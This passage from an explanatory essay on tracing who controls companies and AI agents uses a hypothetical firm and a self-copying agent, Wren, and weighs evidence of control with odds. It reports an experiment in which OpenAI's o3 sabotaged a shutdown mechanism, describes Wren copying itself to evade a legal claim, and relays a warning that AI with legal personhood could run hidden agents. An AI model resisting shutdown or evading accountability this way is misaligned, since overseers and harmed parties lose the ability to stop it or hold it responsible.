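Wren is harder to own than an elk because it exists in more than one copy, and someone who captured the cloud copy would have no power over the student's. The rule would also reward people for breaking into cloud accounts, which current US law and cloud contracts prohibit, although Fagan says that legislators could make an exception. Nor would the rule help Larkfield identify who controlled Wren when the story appeared. Someone who captured Wren next month would have had no part in the story, and would have little reason to capture it if they then had to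 answer Larkfield's claim.

Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through an A-corp, the AI-run company with human owners described earlier. Any change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. If all three copies used the same A-corp's certificate, Larkfield could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets without finding out which copy was at fault. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge to supervise the others carefully, because a bad decision could deprive the company of the money and computing power they all need.

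soniafpearson objects that an A-corp needs a human owner, which an untethered agent lacks. The essay also describes an "incidence problem", in which the consequences of a decision fall on something other than whatever made it. For example, Wren could leave the company to face Larkfield's claim and keep operating from the student's computer.

The essay discusses, but does not recommend, requiring untethered agents to hold capital that a court could seize. The threat of losing money would influence an agent only if the agent valued the money, had assets within a court's reach and lasted long enough to suffer the loss. Copying can undermine all three conditions. For example, the prospect of a lawsuit next year would do little to deter a copy that expects to run for an hour.

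Liability also deters an agent only up to the value of what it can lose. If Wren posts a $50,000 bond and each copy causes $40,000 of damage, the victims will recover about 42 cents of each dollar lost. A separate bond for each copy would solve that problem, but only for copies that register. Computing companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents, as Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center suggests by analogy with ships that have no nationality. That check would not cover an agent running on the student's own computer. Another problem is that an agent without an owner has to earn or borrow its bond before it can register.

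Insurance could pay out more than the agent owned, but the insurer would have to decide in advance whether a policy for Wren covered copies made later.

Larkfield's lawyer should contact the three hosts first, because they can stop the copies today. For damages, a registered company or an insurance policy would be more useful to her than the rules about hosts and hunters, but somebody would have had to set up one or the other before Wren published the story.

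### Can an agent be a controller?

The lawyer might decide that Wren itself was in control, which could mean either that it had causal control or that it had legal personhood. An agent has causal control if its own choices make the difference to what happens, and legal personhood if the law lets it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Larkfield is a legal person, but it cannot decide anything without Pell, Marsh or an agent. Wren is not a legal person, though it chooses its own stories. Tornado Cash's pools are not legal persons and do not make decisions. They only carry out fixed steps when a user asks.

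An experiment can provide some evidence of causal control. Suppose an investigator recovers the sources and instructions that Wren had on the morning of the false story, then runs the task 50 times with Wren's model and 50 times with another. If Wren's model usually reports a bankruptcy and the other almost never does, something about Wren's model made the difference. If both usually report it, the sources or instructions are the more likely cause.

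Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents are already best understood as making their own decisions. When a person asks an agent to organise a poetry reading, the agent chooses the venue and guests, resolves any clash of dates, and changes its plan when something goes wrong. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. If an agent can defeat an attempt to stop it, a report that names only its operator as controller could mislead whoever next tries to stop it.

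They think a sanction can change an agent's behaviour if it makes the agent's goals harder to achieve, whatever the agent is like inside. They do not argue that AI systems are conscious or matter morally.

Arbel and colleagues also report the opposite view, held by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause harm. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asks what anyone could do to an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An operator facing a lawsuit could also try to avoid liability by claiming that his agent was the real controller.

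Copies make it harder to sanction the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a society that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never stop Betty. If the twins are happy when either of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and a court would have to punish both. Similarly, fining the cloud copy of Wren would influence the student's copy only if they shared money or goals.

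Both sides could accept that Wren chose the story. They disagree over whether the law should act on Wren or on the people around it, and the answer may depend on whether any such people exist. If the founder can still change Wren's instructions, he controls Wren even though he did not know what it would publish. If nobody can change them, Larkfield has nobody to sue, even if the finding that Wren chose the story is correct.

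Legislators could change that by making agents legal persons. According to soniafpearson, the European Parliament floated "electronic personhood" for robots as early as 2017, while a few US states have recently introduced bills to rule out personhood for AI. In mid-2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. Under such a law, Larkfield would have a defendant but might not be able to find it. Fagan warns that an AI system with legal personality could create untraceable agents, have them do the work, and secretly collect what they earned.

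## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

Investigators rarely see direct proof of control, such as an agent's founder changing its instructions on request. They more often have a few weaker signs, some of which may be false or repeat each other. They have to decide how much these signs prove together and what action that justifies.

### How hard the evidence is to fake

Evidence of control deserves more weight if it would be hard to fake. The table starts with the hardest.

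| Evidence | Example at Larkfield | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated power to move or stop the asset | Marsh suspends an agent within a minute of a request | He may have phoned the engineer, who has the password |
| Instructions and logs made at the time | Login records show who changed the agents' instructions | Someone may have edited the log or borrowed an account |
| Money flows | The wallet pays the daughter's trust | A gift or a loan can look the same |
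| Registers and declarations | Pell appears as the only shareholder | Whoever files the form can put any name on it |
| Association | Marsh and Pell use the same office address | Hundreds of unrelated firms may use it too |

Pell's register entry would be the same whether she owned Larkfield or was fronting for Marsh, so it hardly helps decide between the two.

The ranking has exceptions. A declaration that damages the person who makes it can be stronger evidence than a log, which is why OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack was such good evidence. Payments are hard to fake but easy to misread, and tracing them can introduce new mistakes, as when a Bitcoin clustering rule attributes two strangers' addresses to one owner. Even a demonstrated power proves only that one power, so Marsh's ability to stop an agent doesn't show that he can empty the wallet.

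### Several reports from one source

Suppose five websites report that Marsh runs Larkfield. If they all got the story from the same former employee, the investigator has one witness, who may have a grudge. Shared mistakes are a good sign of copying. If all five say Larkfield has 450 chips when it has 400, they probably have a common source.

*Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that US intelligence analysts work under a directive to cite "the most original source" they can use. An analyst who has a news story about a government report should therefore get the report itself. If she does this for every story, she will also find out how many separate sources she has.

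An investigator can easily count the same fact twice. If she picked out a company because its director sits on 60 boards, she can't later treat those board seats as new evidence.

### The odds at Larkfield

Suppose the investigator knows that Marsh advises Larkfield but hasn't yet searched his desk. She wants to know whether he has the final say over who rents the chips, or whether Pell could refuse his advice. In her experience, about one in ten advisers like him has the final say, so she starts with odds of 1 to 9 that he does.

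She then finds three signs and gives each a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign would be if Marsh were in charge than if he were not:

- A former tenant says that Marsh overruled Pell about the rent (ratio 4).
- A trade newsletter reports that Marsh runs the company (ratio 3).
- Login records show that Marsh's account made every change to the agents' standing instructions (ratio 5).

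If the signs are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times 3\times 5=\frac{60}{9}$$

Odds of 60 to 9 mean a probability of 60/69, or about 87 per cent. Then she learns that the newsletter's only source was the former tenant. Its report adds nothing to what he told her, so she removes its factor of 3. The odds fall to 20 to 9, and the probability to about 69 per cent.

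All these inputs are judgements. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a security company's account of how it identifies hackers, recommends scoring evidence so that confidence does not depend on one analyst's opinion. Scoring makes the reasoning easier to check, but somebody still has to choose the scores. Another investigator might think that any adviser who was good with computers would edit the agents' instructions, and reduce the 5 to a 2, which would make the probability 47 per cent. If she kept the 5 but thought that only one such adviser in a hundred was in charge, it would be 17 per cent. Repeating the calculation with different inputs shows which one changes the answer most, and that is usually the one to research next.

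Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* suggests that an attribution is good enough to act on when at least two independent lines of evidence support it and the alternatives become less likely. The tenant and the login records are two such lines, and they still leave almost a one-in-three chance that Pell is in charge.

One strong piece of evidence can raise the odds more than several modest ones. Suppose a search of Marsh's desk turns up Pell's undated resignation and share transfer. Marsh might have an innocent reason to keep them, such as security for a loan to her, so the investigator gives them a ratio of 10 rather than 1,000. The odds rise to 200 to 9, a probability of about 96 per cent.

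### How sure to be before acting

Whether 69 per cent is enough depends on what the investigator wants to do. Let *a* be the harm from acting if Marsh is not in charge, and *b* the harm from doing nothing if he is. Acting does less harm on average when the probability *p* that he is in charge satisfies

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose $180,000 will disappear if Marsh is in charge and nobody freezes the wallet. A one-week freeze would cost an innocent Larkfield $20,000 in late fees, so it is justified if the probability that Marsh is in charge is above 10 per cent. A one-year freeze would cost an innocent Larkfield $720,000 in lost business, so it is justified only above 80 per cent. At 69 per cent, the investigator should ask for the one-week freeze and use the time to look for better evidence.

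The formula doesn't specify who bears the harm. A chip supplier that wrongly refuses a sale loses the profit on one order, while the buyer may lose a year's work. A supplier that considers only its own losses will therefore refuse too many lawful buyers.

| Action | Harm if the finding is wrong | How sure to be |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Some lost time and embarrassment | A specific reason is enough, even at 10 per cent |
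| Refuse a sale | The buyer has to find the chips elsewhere, if it can | A serious warning sign that the buyer has not explained |
| Freeze assets | Missed wages and bills, which grow each week | Fairly low for a few days if the money could vanish, and much higher for a year |
| List a company | Cancelled contracts and a damaged reputation | Well above even odds |
| Convict a person | Prison and a criminal record | Beyond reasonable doubt |

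The law doesn't attach a percentage to "beyond reasonable doubt". The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives about 91 per cent. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not.

To put a company on the Entity List, US officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US security or foreign-policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A company can therefore be listed for what it might do, so Megaspeed's listing does not establish that it sent chips to China. According to PocketLaw's *License requirements that apply to entities acting contrary to the national security*, the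 rule also covers "those acting on behalf of such entities", which could include a nominee.

In cases about the US Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", judges ask whether officials had substantial evidence for a listing, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Garcia (2026) notes in the appeal court opinion *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that this threshold "is not high". A court reviewing an official listing usually doesn't decide for itself whether the company belongs there.

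The department said that DJI, a Chinese drone maker, received government assistance. It relied on a news article reporting that DJI was one of 1,636 officially recognised technology centres and that these centres received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not show it was receiving any of them. The court thought the inference was reasonable and held that a bare denial by DJI's lawyers could not rebut it. An investigator can take a ruling like this as showing that the evidence was adequate, but it doesn't establish that the finding is true.

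### Harm to lawful companies

An investigator who misses a hidden controller may let a sanctioned person keep spending, or let restricted chips reach a weapons laboratory. If she names the wrong company, its customers may leave before anyone corrects the mistake.

In June 2026 the Defense Department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, to its list. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts within weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). About 70 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue came from the United States.

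The department published a one-sentence justification. An internal report gave the evidence behind it:

- A state-owned aviation group held 5.32 per cent of WuXi AppTec through a fund.
- The company had allegedly conducted five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that a Chinese defence agency supervises.
- One of its subsidiaries had conducted a study with a military hospital.

Even if all of this is true, it does not show that the Chinese military controls WuXi AppTec. Since December 2024, a "close formal or informal association" has been enough under the law, so being on the list is not evidence of control.

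On 7 August the court barred the department from enforcing the listing while the case continues. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found all three reasons factually deficient. The ruling is preliminary, so the department could still win.

*WuXi AppTec Added to DOW's 1260H List* (Werner, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June list has 188 companies. If officials were 87 per cent sure of each entry, and their confidence was accurate, about 24 of the companies would not belong there.

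Relying on nationality can produce even more mistakes. Suppose a cloud provider has 200 customers with Chinese owners, and four of them secretly rent chips for blacklisted companies. Refusing all 200 would stop those four but also punish 196 lawful firms. Chinese ownership can't help the provider find the four, because all 200 customers have it, but bank records or job logs might. The provider does have to check where a customer is headquartered when the law depends on it, as the remote-access rule does, but a Chinese headquarters is not evidence that the customer is secretly acting for someone else.

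### Notice, reasons and a chance to reply

In November 2025, representatives of WuXi AppTec met Defense Department officials to argue that the company should stay off the list. They did not know that the deputy secretary had written to Congress the previous month to say it should be added. They first saw excerpts of the department's evidence during the lawsuit. A company has little chance to correct a mistake in such a meeting because it has to guess what officials believe.

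A US appeal court has since required more. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) explains that the department should have shown Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The department objected that a warning might lead companies to hide their owners or move assets into new firms, which is a reasonable worry for anyone investigating nominees. But it could not explain how a warning would lead Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on the list, to do this.

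Officials can sometimes act before hearing from the people affected. The court gave the example of a yacht, which its owner might have moved, hidden or destroyed if warned of the seizure. A cryptocurrency wallet is easier to empty than a yacht is to hide, so there would be a good case for freezing Larkfield's wallet today and hearing from Pell and Marsh tomorrow. There is usually much less reason to publish someone's name without warning.

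Officials must also have their reasons when they make the decision. The department's report on DJI had a section arguing that the company contributed to China's defence industry, but everything except the heading is blacked out in the public version. A lower court upheld that conclusion using evidence from elsewhere in the file. The appeal court sent the question back because judges can rely only on the reasons officials gave. The lower court may now read the secret section and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

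These safeguards are uneven. DJI lost its claim to advance notice four days before Hesai won its own. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI leads the market. Hesai pointed out that listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for certain government contracts, an argument that DJI had not pursued. Although Hesai won, the court left its listing in place while the department reconsiders it.

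Court review worked better for the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The US Defense Department listed the company under an older law on 14 January 2021, and a court blocked the listing on 12 March. Morrison Foerster's *US Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation* (2021) quotes the court's finding that Xiaomi was run by its independent board and controlling shareholders and was "not effectively controlled" by the Chinese state. The government later agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list, according to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*.

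A private supplier can copy the useful parts of this process with little effort. Before it drops a customer, it can tell them which fact caused concern, allow ten days for a reply, and have someone who didn't make the first decision read the reply. Its message to the customer should leave out details that would show a dishonest one which records to destroy.

### A model finding

"Marsh controls Larkfield" would be a poor finding. It is wrong about the wallet, which also needs Pell's key, and it leaves out when he had control and what the evidence is.

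Readers also need to know how far to trust a finding. The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Since 2007, US analysts have had to state their confidence and "explain the basis for ascribing it".

A better finding about Larkfield might read:

> Owen Marsh very likely (about 96 per cent) had the final say over who rented Larkfield Ltd's 400 AI chips between 1 October 2024 and 2 October 2026. On 2 October 2026 he could also have replaced Nora Pell, the company's director and shareholder. He did not choose the jobs that tenants ran, and he could not spend from the company's wallet without Pell's key. On 2 October investigators found Pell's resignation and a transfer of her shares in Marsh's desk, both signed but undated. Login records for the whole period show that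 his account made all 14 changes to the agents' standing instructions. A former tenant says that Marsh overruled Pell about the rent. A newsletter made a similar claim, but the tenant was its only source, so it does not count as separate evidence. Marsh says that he only gave advice, but he has not explained the signed papers. Confidence in the 96 per cent estimate is moderate, because Larkfield kept the login records and could have altered them. The finding would need to change if Marsh held the papers as security for a loan, if someone else used his account, or if Pell had rejected a tenant he wanted and kept her job.

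The finding dates the two powers differently because the papers are undated. Marsh may have had the papers for two years or two days, so the finding claims only what investigators can show.

It also gives probability and confidence separately. The 96 per cent is the investigator's best estimate, and "moderate" means that the estimate could change a lot if one piece of evidence proved unreliable. If the login records were worthless, for example, the probability would fall to about 82 per cent.

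### When to look again

A finding can go out of date while all its evidence remains true. For instance, if new shareholders bring sanctioned people's combined stake in a company to 50 per cent, the company's legal position can change even if the same person still gives the orders.

A change to the list of administrators or key holders needs checking. A data centre should recheck a customer that changes owners or begins to resell capacity, because the remote-access rule can require a licence for chips already installed. An operator should repeat any tests for favouritism after a model update.

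If a later event affects a finding, the investigator needs to redo only the affected part. For example, if Marsh sells his interest in Larkfield next year, the sale won't change who chose the tenants in 2025.

Some changes leave no obvious trace, so findings also need a review date. The Defense Department has to revisit its list at least once a year. DJI has been on it since 2022, and the June 2026 list includes some new reasons for keeping it there. Those reasons may reflect new evidence, but a reviewer who looks only for more reasons to keep a name will usually find some. The review is better done by someone who did not write the original finding and who starts by looking for facts that would overturn it.
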